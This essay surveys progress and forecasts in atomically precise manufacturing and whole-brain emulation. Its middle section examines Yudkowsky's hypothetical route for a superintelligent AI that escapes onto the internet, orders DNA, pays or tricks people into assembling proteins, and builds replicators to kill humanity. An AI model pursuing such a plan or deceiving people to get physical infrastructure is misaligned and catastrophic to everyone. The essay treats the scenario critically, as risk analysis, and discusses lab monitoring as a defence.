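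The list of reactions is still short, however, and covers only hydrogen, carbon and silicon on one type of crystal surface, at −196°C or colder. Blue and colleagues all work or have worked for a company that wants to sell the technology, and they have not made their underlying data public. Independent replication would make the results more convincing.

A machine that copies itself is much further away. If the one-picogram machine in the earlier example were made of carbon, it would contain about 50 billion atoms. The largest carbon pattern so far has 18. Placing all 50 billion would take about 48,000 years at one pair of atoms a minute, or about four minutes at the 100 million reactions a second that Drexler described.

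Besides working faster, a self-copying machine would have to make or reload its own tools and build motors, conveyors and controls. Each of the company's tools works for only one transfer, and chemists make new ones by ordinary synthesis. None of the structures made so far is a working machine part.

### What arrived instead

The official American definition of nanotechnology, given in the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), covers research and development at the atomic, molecular or macromolecular level. This is broad enough to include carbon nanotubes and many other new materials. Drexler complains that the word was "hijacked" to fund them. Open Philanthropy did not count such materials as atomically precise manufacturing, because they do not let anyone program the production of large objects.

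Other researchers learned to build precise structures by imitating cells. Strands of DNA stick together where their sequences match, so a designer can choose sequences that assemble into a planned shape. Richard Jones, a physicist who has criticised Drexler's approach for two decades, describes this in *The slow road to digital matter* as a limited version of what Drexler wanted. He also points to the molecular motors for which Ben Feringa shared a Nobel Prize in 2016, and to the particles that carry messenger RNA in covid vaccines. DNA structures and molecular motors have been made in the laboratory but are not in mass use, while the vaccine particles have been given to a great many people.

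Protein design is the advance closest to Drexler's original plan. In 1981 he proposed that engineers would first learn to design proteins and then use them to build machines that could position reactive molecules. A protein is a chain that folds into a particular shape, and for decades scientists struggled to predict that shape or to find a chain that would fold into a shape they wanted. AI systems have made both tasks easier. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and newer programs design proteins that do not exist in nature.

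### Why has it taken so long?

Like Drexler, Kurzweil expected faster progress. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* (2003), he predicted that molecular assembly would be helping to fight poverty and disease by the 2020s. In his 2005 book on the Singularity, he predicted full molecular nanotechnology around 2025, a few years before superhuman AI.

Many supporters blame scientific politics. They say established scientists dismissed Drexler's ideas and steered funding to conventional materials research. The New Atlantis, an American journal, argued in 2004 that when politicians discussed nanotechnology's industrial potential, they believed they were investing in Drexler's vision. Jones finds the political explanation unconvincing. He points out that proving a Nobel laureate wrong is good for a scientist's career, and that an American quarrel could not stop researchers in China.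 The point about China is a strong argument against the idea that a few critics blocked an easy technology, but a weaker one against the idea that the technology needs a large, coordinated project that no country has tried.

With a dedicated team and a large budget, CBN's project achieved reliable reactions that earlier researchers had not, so lack of effort was probably part of the problem. But seven years after the announcement, its published structures contain tens of atoms at most, so lack of money was probably not the only problem. *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, a blog post, takes a similar view. It says that society rarely mounts projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but that Drexler also underestimated how much basic science he needed.

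Jones thinks the practical difficulties were greater than the theorists realised. He listed six in 2005 and saw little progress on any of them about 20 years later. His deeper objection is that Drexler drew the wrong lesson from biology. Cells prove that molecular machines are possible, but they don't work like small factories. In the watery interior of a cell, molecules are constantly jostled, surfaces stick together and momentum has almost no effect. Cells exploit these conditions by letting parts assemble themselves and change shape.

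This is a serious objection to tiny rigid robots in the bloodstream. It is weaker against a sealed factory with no liquid, although heat would still shake the parts and surfaces would still attract each other. Drexler also told Open Philanthropy that the first devices should work in liquid and assemble themselves, and that engineers could then reduce the liquid step by step. The experiments in Ottawa do not settle the matter, because they were done in extreme cold, which suppresses most of the shaking. Nobody has shown that stiff machinery can do this chemistry at room temperature.

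Drexler's explanation of why molecular manufacturing has not arrived has changed in emphasis. In 2015 he stressed organisation, saying that the work needed a large engineering team drawn from several sciences and that small specialised laboratories don't work that way. He did not expect a nanofactory within ten years, though he thought a well-run project might build one in that time. None had appeared by 2025. In his 2024 article he described protein design as the long-standing obstacle and said that AI had removed it. He still expected many further steps, through several generations of materials and devices.

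Although his designs had inspired the fear of nanotechnological war, he also told readers of that article that they could largely set nanotechnology aside when thinking about AI. He thought advances in robotics and automated research would have broadly similar effects, so AI mattered most and the physical technologies came second.

Better design may not be enough, even on the protein route. Drexler has backed MSEP.one, a free program for designing molecular machines. One objection in the discussion of *Drexler's Nanotech Software* is that a lack of designs is not the obstacle. People once expected engineered proteins to take over much of industrial chemistry, but companies that make hydrogen from water are installing equipment based on iridium, a rare metal, instead of modified enzymes. Until someone explains why, better protein design does not guarantee that anyone can build factories with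 proteins.

### Which obstacles would remain if AI did the research?

Scientific politics would matter much less with AIs doing the research, because they could work across several sciences at once and would not need to protect their careers. Somebody would still have to provide laboratories and money. AI has already made designing individual proteins much easier.

AI would reduce the practical difficulties, but it is hard to estimate by how much, because calculation cannot yet replace experiment. Blue and colleagues calculated the strength of the two bonds that might break as their original tool pulled away, and the values differed by less than 1 per cent. Their model was too crude to predict which bond would break, so they had to find out by experiment. An AI with better simulations might need fewer trials, but it would still need some, and each would take time on a real instrument.

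Jones doubts that AI would help if Drexler's whole approach is mistaken. If heat and surface forces make stiff molecular machinery unworkable at ordinary temperatures, an AI could not make it work either. But Jones is too pessimistic in one respect, because an AI might abandon that approach and build on proteins and DNA instead. The resulting machines would have different abilities, so an argument that relied on the speed and strength of Drexler's factories might not apply to them.

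## Could a superintelligent AI build nanotechnology quickly?

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued since 2006 that a superintelligence with only an internet connection could have molecular nanotechnology within about a week. The AI would have to do almost all the research by calculation, because a week leaves time for hardly any experiments. AI has since solved some very hard problems by calculation, but people still have to make new molecules to find out what they do.

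### The one-week route

Yudkowsky (2008) published the route in a chapter on AI in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He still wanted safe AI to come before nanotechnology, but he now also described nanotechnology as something a hostile AI could make for itself.

In this route, the AI first learns to predict how proteins fold, well enough to design proteins for particular jobs. It then emails DNA sequences to companies that make molecules to order, and pays someone to mix what they send or tricks someone into doing it. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine that works in water, as the machinery of cells does, and accepts instructions from outside. The AI uses this machine to build a better one, and repeats the process until it has molecular nanotechnology.

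Yudkowsky guessed that an AI might build nanotechnology a week after solving protein folding. He imagined an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person, so a week would give it about 19,000 years of thought, and it might find a better way than the one he described. The AI's aim would be what he called "rapid infrastructure", a means of changing the physical world on a large scale at its own speed.

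The schedule has almost no room for mistakes. Some laboratories at the time advertised a 72-hour turnaround, so two orders with shipping would fill the week. If the first mixture failed, the AI would also need time to work out why and redesign the proteins before ordering again.

### What a lower bound proves

In June 2022 Yudkowsky described this route again, with a more specific ending, in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will kill everyone. In this version the AI's machines are "diamondoid bacteria", microscopic replicators that run on sunlight and build themselves from elements in the air. They spread around the world, hide in human bodies and kill everybody at once. Yudkowsky calls this his "lower-bound model" of how a sufficiently powerful AI would win.

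If a human can describe one plan that would defeat humanity, that plan sets a lower bound, or minimum, on what a superintelligence could do, because the superintelligence could use it if it found nothing better. This argument doesn't require predicting which plan the superintelligence would choose, so it still holds even though the superintelligence would probably choose a different one.

However, the plan has to work. If a wall blocks the visitor's route, the 20-minute figure has no basis, although another route may be just as short.

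Yudkowsky supports his lower bound with detailed analyses of what nanotechnology could physically do. Such analyses, of which Drexler's is the best known, cover the strength and speed of finished machines, so they are a poor guide to how many prototypes would fail first. Even if every calculation is right, they set a minimum for what a superintelligence could eventually build, not for what it could build in a week.

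In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky also makes a more modest argument. He recommends that designers assume an AI will have unlimited power, because a design that would hurt people under that assumption is flawed even if the AI never gets that power. This is like a safety margin in engineering, where a bridge designer can plan for a 60-tonne lorry without believing that one will ever cross. Designers can follow this rule without evidence about nanotechnology, but such evidence is needed to support a forecast that everyone will die within days of an AI's escape.

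*AGI Ruin* also describes using nanotechnology to prevent a catastrophe. Yudkowsky argues that the first people to build a safe AGI would need it to perform a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop anyone else from building an unsafe one. His example, which he doesn't advocate, is using nanomachines to destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI. He uses it to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be. An AI that powerful could also kill everyone, so its makers would have to get its aims right on the first try. If even a superintelligence needs years to develop nanomachines, both this pivotal act and an attack using nanomachines would be delayed by years.

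### The argument from biology

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give their fullest case in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, on the *If Anyone Builds It* website that supplements their 2025 book. They start by pointing out that molecular machines already exist. Algae are solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, and they can double their numbers in less than a day. Inside every cell, ribosomes follow instructions to assemble proteins, some of which make other materials, such as bone and wood. The laws of nature therefore allow a tiny factory that follows instructions and copies itself.

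They also argue that engineers can do better than evolution, which modifies existing organisms in small steps and cannot start over. In giraffes, for example, a nerve between the brain and the throat runs all the way down the neck and back up, about 4.5 metres, because it follows a route that was short in their fish ancestors. Evolution also builds mostly with proteins, which hold their shape through forces at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. Weakly held molecules are easier to alter by random mutation, but engineers don't need that advantage.

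Yudkowsky and Soares cite Robert Freitas's 1998 design for an artificial red blood cell as an example of what stronger materials might allow. The cell is a diamond-like pressure tank that would, in theory, deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of real cells. They accept that Freitas's exact design might fail, but point out that engineers need only one design that works.

They think a superintelligence could find such designs quickly because the task seems to them "mostly like a cognitive challenge". They expect AIs to think at least 10,000 times faster than people and to need only fairly brief testing. *AGI Ruin* adds that a much smarter mind could learn more from the same evidence. A yes-or-no observation can at best rule out half the possibilities, so 20 perfectly chosen observations could pick out one in about a million. People usually learn far less from 20 observations.

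This is a good case that better molecular machines are possible, but a weaker one that they could come quickly. The supplement itself cites the physicist Richard Feynman, who calculated in 1959 that all the information in the world's books could fit into a speck of material an eighth of a millimetre wide. More than 60 years later, the storage element of a memory card is several times wider than Feynman's speck and holds about one fifty-seventh as much. Feynman was right about what physics allowed, but the industry took decades to get this close.

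### Would the chemistry work?

The route starts with soft proteins in water and ends with machines made of something like diamond, but a protein machine made in a beaker could not simply start making diamond. The carbon fragments that could build diamond at ordinary temperatures are so reactive that they would attack water and proteins, which is one reason the experiments in Ottawa took place in a vacuum. A protein arm would also be too soft to place an atom accurately.

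Yudkowsky and Soares answer that proteins could make a slightly stiffer and more precise tool, which could make a better one, so proteins would not have to build advanced nanotechnology directly. Drexler also expects several generations of materials between proteins and his proposed factories. Bone and wood show that proteins can make things stronger than themselves, but both form in wet conditions. Nobody has worked out the later stages in enough detail to know how many there would be or whether each could make the next.

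An AI could avoid the problem by using modified algae or bacteria, which certainly can copy themselves. But living cells would be less useful to it than Drexler's replicators, which the supplement describes as doubling every hour. At one doubling a day, growth that would take those replicators 80 hours would take 80 days, leaving people much longer to notice and respond. The AI would also have to make the cells communicate with one another and run its software, and no known organism does anything like that.

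### An AI would still need human industry

An AI depends on people for chips and electricity. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, a 2023 post, accepts that an AI might find easier ways than nanotechnology to kill nearly everyone. But most of those ways would leave it with no source of new chips or power, so an AI that wanted to survive could not just release a weapon. This is why *AGI Ruin* claims that an AI could become "independent of human infrastructure", and why the scenario includes factories.

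*Contra EY*, a reply to *AGI Ruin* from the same month, uses a pencil to show how much infrastructure an AI would have to replace. A pencil's wood, graphite, metal and rubber come from different industries in different countries. Taking over existing factories would not solve the problem, because even a highly automated factory makes a fixed range of goods and relies on people to load materials and adjust the machines. A new computer chip takes about 14 to 24 weeks to pass through an existing production line.

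One reader replied that an AI might not need mass production. A workshop can sometimes make a few copies of a specialised device without the supply chain needed to make millions, and an AI would need only one machine if that machine could copy itself. The AI could also cooperate with people while they built robots and automated factories for their own reasons, until it no longer needed them.

These replies persuasively counter the idea that an AI's dependence on human industry would keep people safe indefinitely. Even *Contra EY* forecasts that an AI would spend at least 30 years gaining control of supply chains and then destroy humanity. The objection is a reason to expect a delay, whose length depends on how soon the AI could develop a substitute for human industry.

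### Can thinking replace trial and error?

*Contra EY* bases its figure of 30 years on the history of invention. The Wright brothers took 4 years to build a working aeroplane, and it took another 23 years for anyone to mass-produce one. Messenger RNA vaccines took 36 years to go from the first laboratory synthesis to mass production. Moderna made its first batch of covid vaccine only 45 days after scientists had sequenced the virus, but it drew on those decades of earlier work. A nanofactory would be more like a first invention, such as the original aeroplane, than a new version of an existing technology.

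Those figures are a poor guide to how long the experiments themselves must take. They include years when few people were working on the problem, when money was short or when engineers were waiting for better materials. An AI that worked on nothing else could avoid some of those delays.

A better argument for experiment is that nobody has yet tested the parts a designer would need. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process* points out that an experienced engineer can often design a complicated circuit board that works the first time, because manufacturers have already tested every component. Nobody has a catalogue of tested parts for nanomachines, so someone would have to measure how the new parts behave, however intelligent the designer is.

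The usual reply is that physicists already know the laws that govern atoms, so an AI could calculate how any part would behave. This is difficult because of the amount of calculation required. An exact quantum description of *n* interacting particles with two possible states each generally requires 2ⁿ numbers, which is about 1,000 for 10 particles and more than a million billion for 50. A useful machine would have many thousands of atoms.

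Chemists therefore use approximations, some of which are fast and fairly accurate. Readers of the 2023 post argued that an AI could invent better ones. They also argued that it could reserve the most demanding calculations for a few small parts and combine those parts using simpler rules, as chip designers do with transistors. These are strong replies, because a working design doesn't require a perfect simulation. But approximations still fail in some cases, and chemists often need an experiment to find out which, as the Ottawa chemists learned when they could not calculate which bond in their tool would break. An AI that had just escaped onto the internet might also lack the computing power for the hardest calculations.

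Another reply is that clever reasoning can make an obvious experiment unnecessary. Scientists learned what the Sun is made of by studying its light, although someone in the 1500s might have thought this would require going there. But they could interpret that light only because chemists had heated the same elements in laboratories and recorded the colours they gave off, so the reasoning still depended on experiments with those elements.

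Engineers also cope with ignorance by leaving a margin for error. Drexler gives the example of a water pipe, which delivers water reliably even though nobody can predict the turbulence inside it. The 2023 post agrees that engineers do this, but argues that they find reliable designs by testing many unreliable ones.

### What happened after AI solved protein folding

Protein folding is the only part of the route that has had a real test. Yudkowsky says people told him in 2008 that a superintelligence was very unlikely to solve it. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which was nowhere near a superintelligence, accurately predicted the structures of many proteins.

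Yudkowsky used this history in his response to the 2023 post. He wrote that he had once considered protein structure prediction the hardest or least likely step toward nanotechnology. He had claimed only that a superintelligence could manage specially chosen proteins that fold predictably, and AlphaFold did better than that. In his view, the reasoning now used to rule out designing nanomachines without experiments would have ruled out AlphaFold too.

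He was right about protein folding, and his critics should be less sure that other problems can't be solved by calculation. But if protein folding was the hardest step, the later ones should have been easier, and nobody has completed them in the six years since. This suggests that he misjudged which step was hardest. It doesn't refute his claim about what a superintelligence could do, because none has been trying.

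AlphaFold 2 also did less than the route requires, since it predicted a protein's shape from its sequence, whereas the route requires an AI to design several proteins that work together. *Contra EY* noted in 2022 that AlphaFold 2 gave a single stable shape for each protein, although real proteins move, and that it left out the metals and small molecules many proteins need. Newer programs handle many of these cases and can design new proteins, but designers still make and test their candidates to see which work.

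AlphaFold's success also depended on experiments, because it was trained on a public database of protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. No such database exists for artificial molecular machines, so an AI could not learn to predict their behaviour in the same way until somebody had built and measured many of them.

### A proof and an enzyme

A result from 2026 shows how much faster AI can work when a computer can check its answers. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that he had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct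 the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

In a draft of the chapter that contains the one-week route, Yudkowsky (2006) had explained that such length is not a problem, because a proof with billions of steps is as trustworthy as a very short one if a computer checks each step.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted for editing genes. CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reported that the system's function was still unknown in early October. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said that a team there had already shared essentially the same unpublished finding with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying,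 and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

The search took less than a day, but the enzyme's function was still unknown weeks later. An enzyme's sequence in a DNA database is often not enough to show what the enzyme does in a cell. Biologists usually have to make the enzyme and test it, and each attempt can take days or weeks. By contrast, an AI writing a proof in Lean can learn almost at once that a step is wrong and try another.

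The contrast between the two examples shows that success in mathematics is weak evidence for the one-week route, though two examples cannot establish how long laboratory work would take a superintelligence. A few weeks is not long to wait to learn an enzyme's function, and a superintelligence might direct hundreds of laboratories at once. Success at Go, which Yudkowsky uses in *AGI Ruin* to show how fast an AI can overtake people, is also weak evidence. AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, surpassed human players after about a day of playing against itself, and it could determine the winner of each game from the rules. Yudkowsky recognises this difference elsewhere in the list, where he says that a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology would cost too much and concludes that the AI would have to apply skills it had learned on other problems.

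Without tests along the way, small chances of error add up. Suppose a design depends on 200 separate predictions about how molecules will behave, and each has a 99 per cent chance of being right. The chance that all 200 are right is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. If each prediction were 99.9 per cent likely to be right, that chance would rise to 82 per cent, so greater accuracy would help a great deal. The AI could also try ten different designs at once. If each had an independent 13 per cent chance, at least one would work about 76 per cent of the time. But if all ten relied on the same mistaken approximation, they would probably fail together.

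### How much could an AI do by calculation alone?

The dispute over the one-week route is mostly about how much of the work an AI could do by calculation alone. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that thinking a thousand times faster need not produce technology a thousand times faster. They compare it to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the trip is only 2.5 times faster.

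The same arithmetic applies to nanotechnology. Suppose people would need 30 years to develop it, and suppose the AI's thinking takes no time at all. The time it needs then depends only on how much of the 30 years must still go on experiments and construction:

| Share of the 30 years that remains | Time to nanotechnology |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3 years |
| 1% | 16 weeks |
| 0.1% | 11 days |
| 0.06% | 1 week |

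An AI could reduce the share by learning more from each experiment or by running many at once, but not by thinking faster. To finish in a week, it would have to eliminate more than 99.9 per cent of the time. To finish in a year, it would have to eliminate about 97 per cent, which is much easier to believe of a superintelligence. So someone who rejects the one-week timeline can still expect nanotechnology to follow fairly soon after superintelligence.

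Nobody has a good estimate of the share. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* argues that people have thought hard about how capable AIs might become, but not about how difficult particular technologies would be to develop. It proposes that researchers choose one technology, define it concretely and state their assumptions about the AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what physical equipment they control. For nanotechnology, a useful measure would be how often a new molecular machine works the first time anyone makes it. If that rate rose close to 100 per cent for complicated designs, the one-week route would become much more plausible.

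The answer also affects how people could protect themselves. If an AI must run many experiments on molecular machines, someone has to supply the laboratories, and governments could watch for unusual work there. They would have very little to watch if the AI needed only a few mail-order deliveries. The 2023 post suggests a worldwide warning system to detect unusual laboratory work and says it might be wise to keep advanced AI out of biotechnology laboratories for now.

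## What was brain emulation expected to do, and how far has it come?

In 2000 Yudkowsky chose to work on AI instead of brain emulation, which he did not expect until about 2040. He was right that AI would come first. It has advanced far without copying anyone's brain, while nobody has fully emulated the brain of any animal, even a worm with about 300 neurons. However, the more careful forecasts put human brain emulation in the middle of this century, so they have not been proved wrong yet.

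### How to emulate a brain

A team needs images of the preserved and sliced brain that are detailed enough to show synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. Electron microscopes can produce them if the slices are tens of nanometres thick. A newer method, expansion microscopy, uses a polymer like the absorbent material in nappies to swell the tissue to as much as twenty times its normal size, so that light microscopes can show the same structures. It also lets researchers stain particular proteins, which electron microscopes mostly cannot show.

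Software then traces each neuron through the images, and people correct its mistakes, such as splitting one neuron in two or joining two neurons. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), checking takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is larger and has more branches.

The resulting map shows which neurons connect but leaves out much of what they do. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) lists some of the missing facts, including the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron. The team therefore needs equations for how neurons respond to their inputs, and recordings from living brains to set the numbers in those equations. It also needs rules for plasticity, the way connections strengthen, weaken, appear and vanish with experience. Finally, a computer runs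 the model, preferably connected to a simulated body that supplies sensations and carries out movements.

### What emulation was meant to do

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out these steps in a 2008 technical roadmap. They concluded that human emulations should be possible before mid-century if modelling the electrical behaviour of neurons was enough. If the details of proteins and other molecules also mattered, emulation would need far more computing power and come later.

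The economist Robin Hanson centred his forecasts on emulation, which he saw as a rival path to machine intelligence. In 2008 he debated Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky expected one project's self-improving AI to outstrip the rest of the world quickly, while Hanson thought emulations were more likely to come first. A firm that had scanned one good worker could make as many copies as its computers could run, so wages would fall towards the cost of running a copy and the economy would grow extremely fast. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, he suggested that such an economy might double every month or so.

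Hanson expected many firms to share in this growth, so he did not expect one machine to take over. He also thought AI would improve through many small innovations spread across many firms, so his main objection to Yudkowsky remains even if emulation never arrives and his picture of a society of copied workers fails.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* presented brain emulation partly as a second route to machine intelligence. If programmers never worked out how to write an intelligent machine, engineers might still copy a brain, which made superintelligence more likely to arrive eventually. Bostrom wrote that emulation would not succeed within about the next fifteen years, because several of the technologies it needed did not exist. That forecast has about three years left to run and looks likely to hold.

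He also thought partial success could be dangerous. Long before anyone could emulate a whole brain, neuroscientists might learn enough for engineers to use some of the brain's methods in AI. This "neuromorphic AI", as he called it, could have much of the brain's power without human motives, and its makers might not understand it. Work aimed at a safe kind of machine intelligence could therefore produce an unusually dangerous kind first.

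Emulations might also solve the problem of AI safety before anyone built a superintelligence. A copy of a kind and careful person would presumably begin with that person's values, whereas an AI's makers would have to instil values in it. Trusted copies could then work on the problem at high speed. Bostrom pointed out that even if this worked, somebody would probably still build AI later, so humanity would have to survive two dangerous transitions, first to emulations and then to AI.

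### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

The most famous promise came from Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss university EPFL, who had started the Blue Brain Project in 2005. In July 2009 he told a conference in Oxford that he would simulate the human brain in a computer and said, "We can do it within 10 years." Ten years later, Genetic Literacy Project's *The Human Brain Project promised to simulate a human brain* (2019) reported that he had not succeeded.

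In 2013 the European Commission chose Markram's Human Brain Project for one of its largest research programmes, with a planned budget of about €1 billion. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that the project involved about 500 scientists and cost about €600 million before it ended in 2023. It did not produce a working model of a human brain. An expert panel appointed by the Commission still gave it a strongly positive assessment, according to EBRAINS's *Independent expert report*. EBRAINS, the research infrastructure that the project created, has a stake in that assessment, but shared data and software are useful to neuroscience even if the original goal was unrealistic.

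Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024 and declared its mission complete. By then its goal was more modest than the one Markram announced in Oxford. The project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* defines success as overcoming most of the major obstacles to semi-automatically reconstructing model mouse brains. Software that fills a virtual mouse brain with plausible neurons is a real achievement, but it builds a typical brain from averages and inferences, whereas an emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense needs the actual wiring of a particular brain.

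### Forty years with the worm's wiring diagram

The roundworm *C. elegans* ought to be the easiest animal to emulate. Researchers published its connectome in 1986, and an ordinary computer can easily run a model of its roughly 300 neurons. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, produced a simulated worm that crawls, but its nervous system received no sensory feedback from its body. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm added that feedback. It represents 136 neurons in detail and drives a virtual body that zigzags towards a chemical, but it doesn't learn or do most of what else worms do.

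Zanichelli and colleagues give several reasons for the slow progress. The 1986 map combined parts of five worms, and up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age. Neurons also affect each other by releasing chemicals that travel outside the wiring. When experimenters stimulated neurons one at a time and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs, the signals often did not follow the routes the map predicted.

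Researchers have also struggled to record the neurons' activity. The best recordings cover about half the neurons for a few minutes, partly because a crawling worm's head swings by almost twice its own width every second. One group combined recordings from 284 worms and trained artificial neural networks to predict the activity. The networks could predict about 20 steps of 0.7 seconds each, or 14 seconds in total. Based on how much the predictions improved with more data, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that predicting 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

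The worm is good evidence that a wiring diagram is not enough to emulate a brain. It is weaker evidence that emulation is hopeless, because few people have worked on emulating it and nobody has collected the recordings that a good model would need. Schons argues that small animals can be harder to record than large ones. That is a fair point about the worm, but researchers still have to show in other animals that better data produces better models.

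### Has anyone uploaded a fly?

The fruit fly has given the best results so far. In 2024 researchers published a wiring map of a whole adult fly brain, with about 140,000 neurons, after 33 person-years of checking. A team led by Philip Shiu used the map to build a very simple simulation. Every neuron had the same electrical properties, and the strength of each connection was its number of synapses multiplied by one constant, which the team set by trial and error. When the team switched on the simulated neurons that taste sugar, activity spread to the neurons that control feeding, and this activity roughly matched recordings from real flies.

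It is remarkable that such a crude model worked, but most of the simulated brain was silent during the test, and the model could not fly, learn or court a mate. Flies may also be unusually easy to emulate. Mineault points out that fly brains vary little between individuals and that their wiring determines much of their behaviour, whereas the mammalian cortex depends more on learning. Success with a fly is therefore less encouraging for human emulation than it would be if human brains differed only in having more neurons.

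In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this model to a virtual body and posted a video of a fly walking towards food, stopping to clean itself and eating. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's description, and its chief executive appeared to confirm online that the company had uploaded a fly. Within days, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gave a more cautious account. The brain model sends signals through a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands to a fly's body. These signals trigger separate programs for turning, walking, grooming and eating, which engineers had trained to imitate real flies and which move the legs. The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron would affect the body. Learning, hormones and hunger are largely missing.

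The Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit organisation that promotes brain emulation, rejected the claim in Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. It argued that a body programmed to walk and groom could turn almost any signal, even a random one, into something that looks like a fly. Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, had warned the company not to announce an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*

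The critics are right about the video. A simple check would be to scramble the wiring and see whether the virtual fly still reached the food. Shiu's earlier tests of the model without a body are better evidence, because the researchers compared its activity with that of real neurons. Shiu also worked on Eon's fly and co-wrote the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues. The virtual fly doesn't clearly meet that report's definition of emulation.

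A larger map came out in September 2026. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* describes 166,700 neurons in the brain and nerve cord of one male fly. Reconstructing them took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. The nerve cord carries commands to the legs and wings, so modellers may be able to replace some of the hand-built connections that Eon used. Within days, people were posting videos of the virtual fly playing the computer games *Doom* and *Beat Saber*. Mineault looked for the code and found that most of the demonstrations did not use the fly's wiring all the way from sensation to movement. The *Beat Saber* model had been trained on one song, could not play others and made little use of visual input.

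These disputes are partly about what "emulation" means. Zanichelli and colleagues require a "whole brain" emulation to match the brain's internal causes and include at least 90 per cent of its neurons. Carboncopies adds that an upload should carry the memories or synaptic strengths of a particular individual. A model of a typical fly could be very useful to biologists without meeting Carboncopies' standard, but anyone who wants to copy a trusted safety researcher would have to meet it.

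### From a mouse to a human being

Larger brains are much further from emulation, as figures from Zanichelli and colleagues and from Schons show.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Most neurons in one recording | Models so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | Complete | About 150 | Crawling towards a chemical |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Complete | Tens of thousands | Parts of feeding and grooming |
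| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³, about 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million | Pieces of the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³, less than 0.0001% of the brain | Very small samples | Whole-brain simulation with guessed wiring |

The mouse map covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. An American programme aims to scan about one-thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. In 2023 a Wellcome Trust report estimated that a complete mouse map would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging, plus $7–21 billion for human checking. Schons now thinks five years and about $100 million might be enough.

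Most of that saving depends on automating the checking. Google's PATHFINDER software reduces human checking about 80-fold, which would cut the Wellcome Trust's estimate from $7–21 billion to roughly $90–260 million. The forecast is plausible, but nobody has tried the software on a whole mouse brain. It is also encouraging that the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on small animals. Mapping a human connectome for $1 billion would require a further fall to about one cent per neuron.

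Recording neural activity is harder. Current microscopes can follow a million mouse neurons about 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. Schons estimates that a whole mouse brain would need 14 billion a second and a human brain 17 trillion, about 860,000 times the present rate. Light doesn't penetrate far into brain tissue, and electrodes damage it. Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammalian brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

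They propose getting round this by mapping and recording every neuron in small animals, learning to predict what a neuron does from its shape and molecules, and then applying those predictions to larger brains that researchers can only scan. The whole path to human emulation therefore depends on a method nobody has shown to work. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, so more money could speed up progress, but the method could still fail.

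Computers are a smaller obstacle than they once seemed. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China used 14,000 GPUs to simulate 86 billion simple neurons, about as many as a human brain has. The simulation ran at 1/120th of normal speed, taking about ten hours to cover about five minutes of brain activity. But it did not copy anyone's brain. The team guessed the wiring from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show individual neurons, and gave each neuron perhaps a fifth to a tenth of its real number of synapses.

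In Schons's optimistic forecast, researchers will have a good model of a brain with fewer than a million neurons within three to eight years, of a mouse brain in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and of a human brain by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the human date could easily be 20 to 50 years later. The optimistic date is about the same as the one in the 2008 roadmap, so the long-range forecast has hardly moved in 18 years, even though Markram's promise failed badly. This is partly because nobody can test a forecast for the 2040s yet, so the forecast's stability is no assurance that the date will hold.

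### Could emulated researchers make AI safer?

Schons first took up emulation mainly because he hoped it would make AI safer, but he has become less certain because AI is developing so quickly. If dangerous AI arrives in 2030, emulated safety researchers who arrive in 2048 will be too late to help.

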